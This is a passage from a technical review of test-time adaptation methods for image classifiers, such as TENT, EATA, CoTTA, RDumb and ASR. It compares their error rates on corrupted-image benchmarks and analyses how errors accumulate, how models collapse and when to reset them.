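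The easiest way to lower the entropy of the prediction for a single image is to give all the probability to the top-scoring class, even if it is wrong. TENT makes this harder by using one set of γ and β for the whole batch, so any change has to work for many images at once.

The strength of the push depends on how confident the model already is. Suppose only two classes are in play and the leading one has probability *p*. A gradient step then pushes its raw score up in proportion to

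$$p(1-p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

| Leading probability *p* | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward push on its score | 0 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

Entropy minimization adjusts the model most strongly on fairly confident predictions and hardly at all on nearly certain ones. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (Ma, Li and Xiang, 2025) calls this fading "reward collapse" and regards it as a flaw, because the most certain predictions are usually the most reliable to learn from. The paper also describes an "easy-class bias", in which the model increasingly favours classes it already predicts often. After TENT adapted a model to noisy ImageNet pictures in which all classes were equally common, the model predicted some classes far more often than others.

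Their results show how much a reset can matter. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 31.5% without adaptation, 40.0% with TENT and resets, and 31.2% with TENT without resets. Ma and colleagues changed the entropy formula to counter both problems and reached 44.8% with resets and 37.7% without. With a vision transformer, however, TENT was more accurate without resets (58.6%) than with them (53.1%).

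### EATA

EATA, the method of Niu and colleagues, is TENT with two filters and a penalty. It gives each image a weight

$$S(x) = e^{E_0 - H(x)} \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[H(x) < E_0\big] \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\cos(p(x), m) < \varepsilon\big]$$

and lowers *S*(*x*)*H*(*x*) in place of *H*(*x*).

The entropy filter discards images whose entropy is at or above *E*₀, which Niu and colleagues set to 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes, or 0.92 for ten classes. Among the remaining images, those with lower entropy get more weight. A prediction that assigns "cat" a probability of 0.991 has an entropy of about 0.07 and gets a weight of 2.3. An even split between "cat" and "dog" has an entropy of 0.69 and gets a weight of 1.3 if it also passes the similarity filter.

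The similarity filter discards images that would teach the model little that is new. EATA keeps a running average *m* of the output probabilities of the images it has learned from. At each update the new batch contributes 10% to the average and the old average 90%. EATA then measures the angle between a new prediction *p*(*x*) and *m* with the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(p, m) = \frac{\sum_c p_c m_c}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}, \qquad \lVert p\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_c p_c^2},$$

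and keeps only images whose similarity is below the limit ε.

The penalty keeps the model near its source weights. EATA adds

$$\lambda \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{source}})^2$$

to the quantity it lowers, where the θᵢ are the values of γ and β. The factor ωᵢ measures how much the predictions on clean images depend on θᵢ, so the penalty mainly restrains the parameters that matter for clean images. To compute ωᵢ, EATA treats the source model's own predictions on a set of clean images as labels and averages the squared gradients of the resulting loss. Niu and colleagues used 2,000 images for this, and no true labels.

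On ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise at severity 5, the entropy filter lowered TENT's error from 71.6% to 65.7% and the number of images used for learning from 50,000 to 26,694. The similarity filter lowered them further, to 65.0% and 19,121. Run time fell by a smaller proportion, from 113 seconds with TENT to 102 with EATA. Niu and colleagues ran each whole batch through the network to select the images, then ran the selected images through it again to learn from them.

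### CoTTA

Wang, Fink and colleagues designed CoTTA for streams without resets. It uses two copies of the network, a student that learns and a teacher that supplies the labels. Both start as the source model. For each batch, CoTTA does the following:

1. The teacher computes class probabilities *q* for each image. If the source model is unsure about an image, the teacher instead averages its predictions over 32 randomly altered copies, with changes such as flips, colour shifts, blur and noise.
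2. The student changes all its weights, not just γ and β, to bring its own probabilities *p* closer to the teacher's by lowering the cross-entropy
$$L = -\sum_{c=1}^{10} q_c \log p_c.$$
3. The teacher's weights θ′ move a little towards the student's weights θ:
$$\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta' + (1-\alpha)\,\theta.$$
4. Each of the student's weights returns to its source value with probability 0.01.

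The teacher's probabilities also serve as the model's predictions.

The averaging in the third step makes the teacher change very slowly, so a few bad batches have little effect on it. Roy and colleagues give 0.999 as the usual value of α. With that value, the source weights still make up 0.999⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 47% of the teacher after all 750 batches of the abrupt stream.

The random restoration limits how long a mistake can persist in the student. A given weight has a 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% chance of not being restored during the 50 batches of one corruption type, but only about a 5% chance over six types. Unlike a full reset, random restoration doesn't require knowing when the condition changes, and the student never loses everything at once.

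### Results on the abrupt stream

Wang, Fink and colleagues published the first results on the abrupt stream in 2022, and later papers still compare their results with these. The table gives the error rates in percent for six of the fifteen corruption types, with their positions in the stream, and the mean over all fifteen.

| Method | Gaussian noise (1st) | Shot noise (2nd) | Defocus blur (4th) | Brightness (11th) | Contrast (12th) | JPEG (15th) | Mean |
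|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 72.3 | 65.7 | 46.9 | 9.3 | 46.7 | 30.3 | 43.5 |
| Batch statistics | 28.1 | 26.1 | 12.8 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 27.3 | 20.4 |
| TENT with resets | 24.8 | 23.5 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 24.2 | 18.6 |
| TENT without resets | 24.8 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| CoTTA | 24.3 | 21.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 10.6 | 17.3 | 16.2 |

Using batch statistics alone more than halves the source model's error. The further gains from the learning methods are small by comparison, at most 4.2 points on average.

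At first, TENT benefits from keeping what it has learned. Adapting to Gaussian noise helps it on shot noise, where its error is 2.9 points lower without a reset than with one. From the fourth corruption type on, skipping resets does more harm than good. Without them, TENT does worse than plain batch statistics on ten of the last twelve types, and worse than the unadapted model on brightness. This decline is not visible in the mean of 20.7%, because the early gains almost cancel the later losses.

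CoTTA avoids the decline, and Wang, Fink and colleagues added its parts one at a time to find out why. The error was 18.3% with the averaged teacher alone, 17.4% after adding the altered copies, and 16.2% after also adding the random restoration. The restoration helped most late in the stream, for example cutting the error on contrast from 13.6% to 10.6%. The drop from TENT's 20.7% to 18.3% is harder to interpret, because CoTTA also trains all the weights while TENT trains only γ and β.

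### Newer results from 2025 and 2026

Later methods have lowered the error to about 13% on the same stream with the same kind of network, but the best of them use the training images in some form before the test begins.

DMSE, the method of Roy and colleagues, follows CoTTA in using a student and a teacher, but it lets the teacher change faster when the predictions have low entropy. It also pulls the network's internal signals for each image towards a typical example of the predicted class, which it takes from the weights of the last layer. Its error on CIFAR-10-C is 16.4%, or 16.1% when it computes the typical examples from training images. Among the methods in their comparison that use no training data, CoTTA still had the lowest error on CIFAR-10-C four years after its publication. On CIFAR-100-C, DMSE had an error of 30.4%, compared with 32.5% for CoTTA.

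Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation*, compress the training set into a small number of synthetic images. During the test, their method DIPTTA repeatedly passes these images through the current model to keep its reference point for each class up to date as the model changes. It reached 13.9%. DIPTTA needs no original training images once the test starts, but someone with access to them must make the synthetic ones first.

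BEE, from *Learn Faster and Remember More* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025), has the lowest comparable figure, 12.7%. It compares the student and teacher in the middle of the network as well as at the output. It also saves a copy of the student every 30 batches. When a sudden rise in training loss suggests that the condition has changed, BEE blends in the saved copies whose predictions differ most from the student's.

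| Method | Data needed besides the stream | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics | None | 20.4 |
| EATA | Unlabelled clean images | 17.8 |
| DMSE | None | 16.4 |
| CoTTA | None | 16.2 |
| DIPTTA | Synthetic images made from the training set | 13.9 |
| BEE | Warm-up on 50,000 training images | 12.7 |

BEE has another advantage over the others. Before it predicts a batch, it adds the batch to a queue of recent images and makes two updates on random samples from the queue. It can therefore learn from an image, but not its label, before its prediction for that image is scored. This probably explains only part of its lead. On ImageNet-C, the queue lowered BEE's error from 58.6% to 57.9%, and adding a similar queue to other methods made them worse.

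Wang, Dong and colleagues call DIPTTA's 13.9% "state of the art", but that label depends on which methods are compared, and their table doesn't include BEE.

Differences of a point or less between papers mean little, because the results for a single method vary by more than that. RMT, another student–teacher method, has an error of 17.3% in Roy and colleagues' table, 16.7% in Wang, Dong and colleagues' and 14.5% in Yang, Wen and colleagues'. Results vary on the other benchmarks too. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, gives CoTTA an error of 30.5% on CIFAR-100-C and 56.2% on ImageNet-C. Roy and colleagues report 32.5% on CIFAR-100-C and, depending on the length of the stream, 62.7% or 69.7% on ImageNet-C. A fair comparison requires running all the methods with the same code and access to training data.

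Removing resets helps some methods and hurts others. In Wang, Dong and colleagues' tests, TENT's error rose from 18.3% to 20.7%, while DIPTTA's fell from 16.4% to 13.9%. A model that avoids accumulating errors can use what it learned on earlier corruption types, which makes the abrupt stream easier than fifteen separate tests.

### A test of all 75 conditions

The abrupt stream contains only severity 5. In August 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha tested batch statistics, TENT and their own version of EATA in every condition of CIFAR-10-C. They used the standard WideResNet-28-10 and batches of 200 images, and started each method from a fresh copy of the source model in each condition. Every method received the same batches. These are the mean accuracies in percent over the fifteen corruption types:

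| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 86.90 | 81.34 | 74.92 | 67.64 | 56.49 |
| Batch statistics | 90.37 | 88.33 | 86.50 | 83.38 | 79.56 |
| TENT | 90.87 | 89.12 | 87.55 | 84.79 | 81.42 |
| EATA | 90.41 | 88.39 | 86.55 | 83.48 | 79.69 |

At severity 5, the first three rows reproduce the 2022 errors of 43.5%, 20.4% and 18.6% (for TENT with resets) almost exactly.

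Over all 75 conditions, the mean gain was 12.17 points for batch statistics, 13.29 for TENT and 12.25 for EATA. Guha Majumdar and Saha caution that the ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap (for example, 10.28 to 16.29 points for TENT and 9.40 to 15.10 for batch statistics). But the intervals are wide mainly because the gain varies so much between conditions, and this variation affects all three methods alike. Comparing two methods condition by condition would remove most of it. TENT's lead over batch statistics grew steadily from 0.50 points at severity 1 to 1.86 at severity 5, so it is unlikely to be chance.

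Adaptation helped most with noise, where TENT gained 28 points on average. It gained 15 points on blur, 8 on digital damage and 5 on weather. In the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity 5, it gained almost 40 points and reached 66.96%.

The gains from adaptation are smaller than those from better training. TENT's average accuracy over the 75 conditions is 86.75%, while the leading entries on RobustBench reach 92.78% without adapting. The two approaches can be combined, but a gain measured on an ordinarily trained network is weak evidence of how much adaptation would improve a robust one.

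### Conditions in which adaptation did harm

TENT lowered accuracy in six of the 75 conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. Batch statistics and EATA lowered it in the same six and in fog at severity 2. The source model was already at least 90% accurate in these conditions, so adaptation had few errors to correct. Replacing well-estimated stored statistics with those of only 200 images then does more harm than good, and TENT's extra learning step made the losses slightly larger. On the mildest brightness corruption, TENT lost 1.14 points and batch statistics lost 0.79.

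The losses are small next to the gains, but mild conditions may be far more common in use than in the benchmark. Suppose a camera's images come in long stretches of either the mildest brightness corruption, where TENT loses 1.14 points, or severity-5 damage of all types, where it gains 24.93 on average. Adaptation then pays if the share *w* of badly damaged images satisfies

$$24.93\,w > 1.14\,(1-w), \quad\text{or}\quad w > 4.4\%.$$

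The unadapted model would work better for a camera that produces fewer bad images than that. This calculation assumes that TENT is reset before each stretch, as it was in the test.

### Batch size and a short stream

Guha Majumdar and Saha repeated the test with three batch sizes on six corruption types at severities 3 and 5. The mean accuracies were:

| Images per batch | Updates per condition | Batch statistics | TENT | EATA |
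|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 313 | 82.27 | 83.82 | 82.28 |
| 128 | 79 | 83.35 | 85.06 | 83.39 |
| 512 | 20 | 83.62 | 84.77 | 83.80 |

Larger batches give better estimates of the mean and variance, and accuracy with batch statistics rose with batch size in all twelve combinations of corruption type and severity. TENT's accuracy rose throughout in only five. In the other seven, it peaked at a batch size of 128 images and then fell slightly, probably because TENT makes one update per batch, so larger batches mean fewer updates. The test cannot confirm this, because batch size and the number of updates changed together.

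They also ran a stream of 256 batches without resets. It cycled through the six corruption types at severity 5 in blocks of 32 batches, so Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice. No method collapsed. TENT's accuracy rose from 74.37% on the first appearance of Gaussian noise to 76.37% on the second, and from 86.52% to 86.67% for motion blur.

The improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second appearance probably used the same images. TENT may have done better partly because it had already adapted to them. Recomputing batch statistics carries nothing over from earlier batches, so that method's accuracy can differ between two blocks only if the images or their grouping differ. Its accuracy was 72.46% both times for Gaussian noise and 85.94% both times for motion blur. Two exact matches would be very unlikely with new images.

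The stream was also short. Guha Majumdar and Saha do not give its batch size, but the reported accuracies fit batches of 64 images, or 2,048 images per block. Batches of 200 could not produce an accuracy of 72.46%. At 64 images per batch, the whole stream would contain 16,384 images, about a ninth of the abrupt stream. TENT would have classified only 41 more images correctly on Gaussian noise and three more on motion blur.

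### Why EATA was nearly inactive

EATA's accuracy differed from that of plain batch statistics by only 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha conclude that EATA's filtering can restrict learning so much that little adaptation remains. A calculation suggests a more specific cause, their use of settings meant for a data set with 1,000 classes.

Their limit for the similarity filter was ε = 0.05. Suppose the model has predicted all ten classes equally often, so that every entry of the running average *m* is 0.1. The length of *m* is then √(10 × 0.1²) = 0.316. A new prediction that puts all its probability on "cat" has length 1, and its similarity to the average is

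$$\cos(p, m) = \frac{1 \times 0.1}{1 \times 0.316} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32.$$

This similarity is more than six times the limit of 0.05, so EATA discards the image. Less confident predictions have a shorter length ‖*p*‖ and therefore an even higher similarity, so no image can pass when the average prediction is spread evenly over the classes. With 1,000 classes, the same calculation gives 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03, which is below the limit, so confident predictions pass.

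| Prediction | Classes | Similarity to an even average | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one class | 10 | 0.32 | Discard | Keep |
| 90% and 10% on two classes | 10 | 0.35 | Discard | Keep |
| 50% each on two classes | 10 | 0.45 | Discard | Discard |
| All on one class | 1,000 | 0.03 | Keep | Keep |

A real average is never perfectly even, but the unevenness makes little difference. If the other nine classes are equally common, a confident "cat" passes the similarity limit of 0.05 only when cats make up less than about 1.6% of the average prediction. The similarity filter does not apply to the first batch of each condition, because no average exists yet. One update from that batch could account for much of the small difference that remained between EATA and batch statistics.

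Niu and colleagues set ε to 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet, and the penalty weight λ to 1 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Guha Majumdar and Saha used the ImageNet values for both settings. Even if more images had passed the filter, the penalty restraining the model would have been weighted 2,000 times as heavily as in the original CIFAR-10 test.

The entropy filter is unlikely to explain the gap, since its limit was 0.92 in both studies. With that limit and ε = 0.4, EATA learned from an average of 8,153 of the 10,000 images in each condition in Niu and colleagues' test. Its mean error over the 75 conditions was 19.7%, compared with 20.2% for TENT and 28.4% for the unadapted 26-layer network. On the WideResNet at severity 5, with resets, Wang, Dong and colleagues measured errors of 18.1% for EATA and 18.3% for TENT. In the same setup, Guha Majumdar and Saha measured 20.3% for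 EATA and 20.4% for batch statistics alone. Rerunning their test with ε = 0.4 and λ = 1 would show how much of the gap the two settings explain.

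## What happens over gradual and very long streams

On the gradual stream, TENT can do worse than no adaptation. Wang, Fink and colleagues reported mean errors of 24.8% without adaptation, 13.7% for batch statistics, 30.7% for TENT and 10.4% for CoTTA. Two later papers used the same schedule and the same kind of network. *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (Döbler, Marsden and Yang, 2022) tested its own student–teacher method, RMT. Roy and colleagues published the second paper in July 2026. The table gives the errors in percent.

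| Method | Wang, Fink and colleagues | Döbler and colleagues | Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 24.8 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| Batch statistics | 13.7 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| TENT | 30.7 | 20.4 | 24.5 |
| CoTTA | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| RDumb | – | – | 11.8 |
| DMSE | – | – | 10.5 |
| RMT | – | 9.3 | 10.4 |

The three papers report closely matching errors for every method they share except TENT, whose error ranges from 20.4% to 30.7%. The order of the corruption types may explain part of this spread, because Wang, Fink and colleagues averaged over ten random orders and neither later paper reports such an average for this stream. The spread is large enough to change whether TENT collapsed, meaning that its accuracy fell below the source model's. It collapsed in the 2022 test by Wang, Fink and colleagues, but not in the other two.

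### Predicting the scores without running the stream

The gradual schedule visits severities 1 to 4 twice per corruption type and severity 5 once. If a method carries nothing from one batch to the next, the order of the steps cannot affect it, and its error on the stream must be the weighted average

$$E_{\text{gradual}} = \frac{2E_1 + 2E_2 + 2E_3 + 2E_4 + E_5}{9},$$

where *E*ₛ is its mean error at severity *s*. Guha Majumdar and Saha measured these errors in August 2026, starting each method from a fresh copy of the source model in every condition. The table compares the weighted averages with the errors that Wang, Fink and colleagues measured on the actual stream.

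| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted average | Measured on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 13.10 | 18.66 | 25.08 | 32.36 | 43.51 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| Batch statistics | 9.63 | 11.67 | 13.50 | 16.62 | 20.44 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| TENT, reset in each condition | 9.13 | 10.88 | 12.45 | 15.21 | 18.58 | 12.7 | 30.7 (without resets) |

The prediction for batch statistics is (2 × 9.63 + 2 × 11.67 + 2 × 13.50 + 2 × 16.62 + 20.44)/9 = 13.7. This and the prediction for the source model almost exactly match results published four years earlier. For these two methods, the gradual stream is the ordinary benchmark with more weight on the mild severities, so gradual order tests only methods with memory.

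TENT's error on the stream is 30.7%, which is 18.0 points higher than predicted. The images and the update rule are the same, but on the stream TENT keeps its changes from one condition to the next, so these retained changes account for more than half of its error. Later papers report lower errors for TENT, which reduce the gap to 7.7 points (Döbler and colleagues) or 11.8 points (Roy and colleagues), between a third and a half of the total error.

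The prediction for TENT assumes 10,000 images per step, as in the August 2026 test. With shorter steps, a TENT model that was reset before each step would make fewer updates and end up closer to the 13.7% obtained with batch statistics, so the gap would shrink by at most about a point.

Roy and colleagues report 14.2% for batch statistics on the gradual stream, which is half a point too high, although their figure on the abrupt stream is the usual 20.4%. The order of the steps cannot cause this discrepancy, since the method has no memory. The batches themselves must have differed, for example by being smaller.

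### Smoothness and length at severity 5

Döbler and colleagues removed the difference in difficulty by also scoring the severity-5 steps of the gradual stream separately:

| Method | Abrupt stream | Severity-5 steps of the gradual stream | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 43.5 | 0 |
| Batch statistics | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0 |
| TENT | 20.7 | 25.1 | +4.4 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 14.2 | −2.0 |
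| RMT | 14.5 | 10.4 | −4.1 |

They conclude that student–teacher methods can exploit gradual shifts to lower their error at severity 5. But this comparison cannot separate the effect of gradual shifts from the effect of a longer stream. The identical scores for the source model and batch statistics suggest that each step used all 10,000 photographs. In that case, a model has seen an average of 670,000 images before it reaches a severity-5 step in the gradual stream, compared with 70,000 before it reaches a corruption type in the abrupt stream. The extra images could explain both RMT's gain and TENT's loss.

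Gradual change also had mixed effects on other data sets. At severity 5, TENT's error on CIFAR-100-C rose from 60.9% on the abrupt stream to 75.9% on the gradual one, while on ImageNet-C it fell from 62.6% to 58.9%.

Another experiment by Döbler and colleagues held the stream's length constant. They kept all the images at severity 5 and sorted the corruption types by the source model's error. On ImageNet-C, student–teacher methods had 12% lower error when the stream went from easy to hard types than from hard to easy, which shows that order can matter on its own. The experiment supports starting with easy images, but it does not test smooth change because the stream still jumps from one type to the next.

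### How errors accumulate

Because an adapting model learns from its own predictions, a feedback loop can form:

1. The model labels some dogs as cats.
2. The update makes it more confident in those labels.
3. It then labels more dogs as cats.
4. The next update contains more mistakes than the previous one.

A new corruption type can speed up the loop because it causes new mistakes. Wang, Fink and colleagues warn that a model may fail to recover after a run of hard images, even when the next images are only mildly corrupted.

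Döbler and colleagues' results for TENT fit this warning. Its error is 20.4% overall and 25.1% at severity 5, so it averages about 19.8% at severities 1 to 4. With a reset in each condition, the average at those lower severities is 11.9%. Without the resets, error is therefore about 8 points higher at severities 1 to 4 and 6.5 points higher at severity 5. The model itself has deteriorated, and it does not recover when the images become easy again.

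"Collapse" has two meanings in this literature. Press and colleagues use it for any model whose accuracy falls below that of the unadapted one. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, use a stricter definition, in which the model stops predicting some classes that still occur in the stream:

$$\Pr\{Y_t \in \tilde{\mathcal{Y}}\} > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \Pr\{\hat{Y}_t \in \tilde{\mathcal{Y}}\} \to 0.$$

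Here *Y*ₜ is the true class, Ŷₜ is the predicted class, and 𝒴̃ is the set of abandoned classes. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model never predicts "cat" or "dog" but labels every image from the other eight classes correctly. It has collapsed by Hoang and colleagues' definition but not by Press and colleagues', because its 80% accuracy is far above the source model's 56.5% at severity 5.

The range of classes a model predicts can shrink suddenly. In Lim, Hwang and Lee's *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (March 2026), a model adapting on CCC-Hard predicted a wide range of classes at first, but the variety dropped abruptly, and eventually the model predicted none of the ten classes they tracked.

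### Two small models of collapse

Hoang and colleagues analyse a classifier that separates two classes by a single measurement. It keeps a running estimate of each class's mean and updates the estimates from its own labels. Suppose cats average −1 and dogs +1, both are equally common, and 10% of the images that the model labels "cat" are really dogs. The images labelled "cat" then average about

$$0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 1 = -0.8,$$

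and the model's estimate for cats drifts from −1 to −0.8. If the share of mistakes stays at 10%, the drift ends there. If it rises to 20%, the estimate moves on to −0.6. At 50%, the estimate reaches 0, the average of all images. Half of the images labelled "cat" can be dogs only if the model labels everything "cat", so this is complete collapse.

In general, the estimate keeps moving towards the other class as long as

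$$\epsilon_t > 1 - \frac{d_{t-1}}{|\mu_0 - \mu_1|},$$

where εₜ is the share of mistakes among the images labelled "cat", *d*ₜ₋₁ is the distance from the cat estimate to the true mean for dogs, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the two true means. At the start, *d* equals the full distance between the classes, so any mistakes at all cause some drift. Once the estimate has moved to −0.8, *d* is 1.8 and the share must exceed 10% to move it further. A constant error rate therefore does limited damage, and collapse requires an error rate that keeps rising. The speed of the drift depends on the update rate, the balance of the classes and the distance between them.

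Hoang and colleagues impose the rise in mistakes by switching correct labels to wrong ones, to simulate severe shifts and batches dominated by a few classes. They describe how a rising error rate affects the model, but they do not derive the rise itself. The feedback loop is one plausible reason for it.

Press and colleagues used a toy model to explain how the same update rule can first help and then harm. They drew 300,000 points from two classes that differ mainly along one direction, and added noise mostly at right angles to it. A small network with a batch-normalization layer then adapted by entropy minimization. With a noise variance of 4, the network found a good setting and stayed there, but with a variance of 25 it passed through the good setting to a bad one. Stretching the noisy direction produced larger outputs and hence more confident predictions, even though that direction carried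 almost no information about the class.

The toy model also predicts that the adapted weights grow without limit, and Press and colleagues found such growth in a ResNet-50. But the growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so weight size would be a poor early warning of collapse.

### Seven and a half million images

Press and colleagues tested adaptation methods on the ImageNet-C stream, where the corruption changes abruptly, and on CCC. Each CCC run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the ImageNet-C stream. The table gives accuracy in percent. ETA is EATA without the penalty that keeps the model's weights close to their source values.

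| Method | Abrupt ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted ResNet-50 | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| TENT | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA and ETA were both much more accurate than the unadapted network on the shorter stream, but on CCC, CoTTA collapsed at every level and ETA at two of the three. ETA's accuracy of 1.1% on CCC-Medium is an average over whole runs, so its early period of good accuracy must have been short.

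Only EATA and RDumb beat batch statistics at every level of CCC. Using batch statistics alone does not let errors accumulate, and over millions of images this helped more than most of the learning rules did.

CoTTA's poor result may come partly from its settings. Press and colleagues restored 0.1% of the weights to their source values at each step, whereas Wang, Fink and colleagues restored 1%. A weight in Press and colleagues' runs therefore went 1,000 steps on average before being restored, rather than 100.

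EATA's result also depends on the implementation. Press and colleagues used the first 2,000 images of the stream, instead of clean images, to estimate which parameters EATA's penalty should protect. In Lim and colleagues' tests, EATA did slightly better on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium (49.5% and 39.2%) but collapsed on CCC-Hard, where it scored 0.8% and the unadapted network scored 1.3%.

EATA also failed when Press and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer. On the abrupt ImageNet-C stream, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 40.1% to 44.4%. On CCC-Medium, the transformer reached 42.0% without adaptation, 38.5% with EATA and 50.2% with RDumb. A stronger penalty should in principle keep the model closer to its source weights, but raising the penalty coefficient from 2,000 to 3,000 and then 4,000 lowered EATA's accuracy to 27.8% and then 16.5%. A method that is safe on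 one network can thus harm another, even one whose accuracy it improves on a shorter stream.

### A reset every thousand steps

RDumb runs ETA and restores the source weights every 1,000 steps. With batches of 64 images, it resets every 64,000 images, or about 117 times in a CCC run. It has no detection step, so the resets do not depend on changes in the images.

Press and colleagues chose the interval on ImageNet-C's four validation corruption types, which they repeated until the model had processed 750,000 images:

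| Steps between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |

The curve is flat from 500 steps onwards because ETA's accuracy rises quickly and falls slowly. On the validation types, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. ETA therefore stays close to its best accuracy for most of a 1,000-step cycle.

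Frequent resets prevent long-term damage, but they do not guarantee that adaptation improves accuracy. On CCC-Hard, a Swin transformer had an accuracy of 9.3% without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb. RDumb runs ETA and resets the model every 1,000 steps, so any harm ETA does within those steps recurs in every cycle.

The reset interval also has to fit the length of the test. With the usual 200 images per batch, the abrupt CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C streams have only 750 steps, so a model set to reset every 1,000 steps never does. This may explain why, in Roy and colleagues' comparison, RDumb's error on the abrupt CIFAR-100-C stream climbed to 62.6% by the last corruption type, on which the source model's error was 41.2%. On the gradual stream, which has 6,750 steps if each step uses all the photographs, RDumb's mean error was 28.4%, below the source model's 33.6%.

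### PeTTA and recurring conditions

Hoang and colleagues tested for slow failure by having RoTTA, the method from Yuan's 2023 paper on time-correlated streams, adapt to the CIFAR-10-C test set 20 times in a row. RoTTA did well in the first few passes, but its error then rose steadily and exceeded that of the source model, a failure that a single pass would not have revealed.

Their remedy, PeTTA, is a student–teacher method that monitors how far the model has moved from its source. For each class *y*, it compares the current mean of the network's internal signals, μ̂ₜ, with the mean on source images, μ₀:

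$$\gamma_t^y = 1 - \exp\!\big(-(\hat{\mu}_t^y - \mu_0^y)^{T} (\Sigma_0^y)^{-1} (\hat{\mu}_t^y - \mu_0^y)\big).$$

The matrix Σ₀ holds the variances of the signals on source images, so the formula measures distance in standard deviations. If only one signal has moved, a shift of half a standard deviation gives γ = 0.22, one standard deviation gives 0.63, and two give 0.98. When γ rises, PeTTA pulls the student more strongly towards the source weights and updates the teacher more slowly. PeTTA needs a small set of unlabelled source images to compute μ₀ and Σ₀.

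PeTTA stayed stable on the recurring CIFAR-10-C stream and in Lim and colleagues' later tests on CCC. Its accuracy on CCC's three levels was modest, at 36.9%, 22.6% and 6.0%. This was higher than the unadapted network's accuracy but lower than the 42.6%, 27.9% and 6.8% that Press and colleagues measured for batch statistics. Using batch statistics involves no learning and is also stable, so avoiding collapse is a weak achievement for a learning method that is less accurate.

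### Choosing when and where to reset

A reset destroys useful learning along with the errors. Lim and colleagues measured the cost on CCC-Hard by comparing RDumb's accuracy in the ten batches before each reset with its accuracy in the ten batches after. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by 11.55 points on average, and the others raised it by 4.32. The average immediate effect was therefore

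$$0.6 \times 4.32 - 0.4 \times 11.55 \approx -2.0 \text{ points},$$

so RDumb's benefit comes from the failures it prevents later on. After a harmful reset, the model took an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier accuracy, which is a fifth of the cycle.

Their method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), resets only when the model's predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. It averages the raw class scores over a batch, turns the average into probabilities *p̂*, and computes the concentration

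$$C_t = \sum_c \hat{p}_c \log \hat{p}_c.$$

This is the negative entropy of the averaged prediction, so it rises towards 0 as the predictions concentrate on one class. ASR compares *C*ₜ with a running average of its earlier values and resets when *C*ₜ is higher. Comparing with the model's own past also lets ASR work on streams in which some classes really are more common.

ASR then resets only the layers nearest the output, where earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins. For a ResNet-50, the share of layers it resets is

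$$r_t = 0.5 + 20\,(C_t - \bar{C}_{t-1}),$$

up to a maximum of 1. An excess of 0.01 resets 70% of the layers, and an excess of 0.025 or more resets the whole network. Finally, a penalty pulls important parameters back towards the values they had, on average, before earlier resets.

The table shows accuracy on CCC for three methods with different reset policies. ROID, from Marsden's 2024 paper on mixed streams, continually blends the adapted weights with the source weights.

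| Adaptation method | Resets | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | None | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA | Every 1,000 steps | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA | ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | None | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID | Every 1,000 steps | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID | ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |
| PeTTA | None | 36.9 | 22.6 | 6.0 |
| PeTTA | Every 1,000 steps | 36.8 | 22.4 | 5.8 |
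| PeTTA | ASR | 39.4 | 23.5 | 7.3 |

Fixed resets kept ETA from collapsing. They did little for ROID and PeTTA, which already have ways of staying near the source model, and helped ROID only on CCC-Hard. ASR improved all three methods at every difficulty level, most of all on CCC-Hard.

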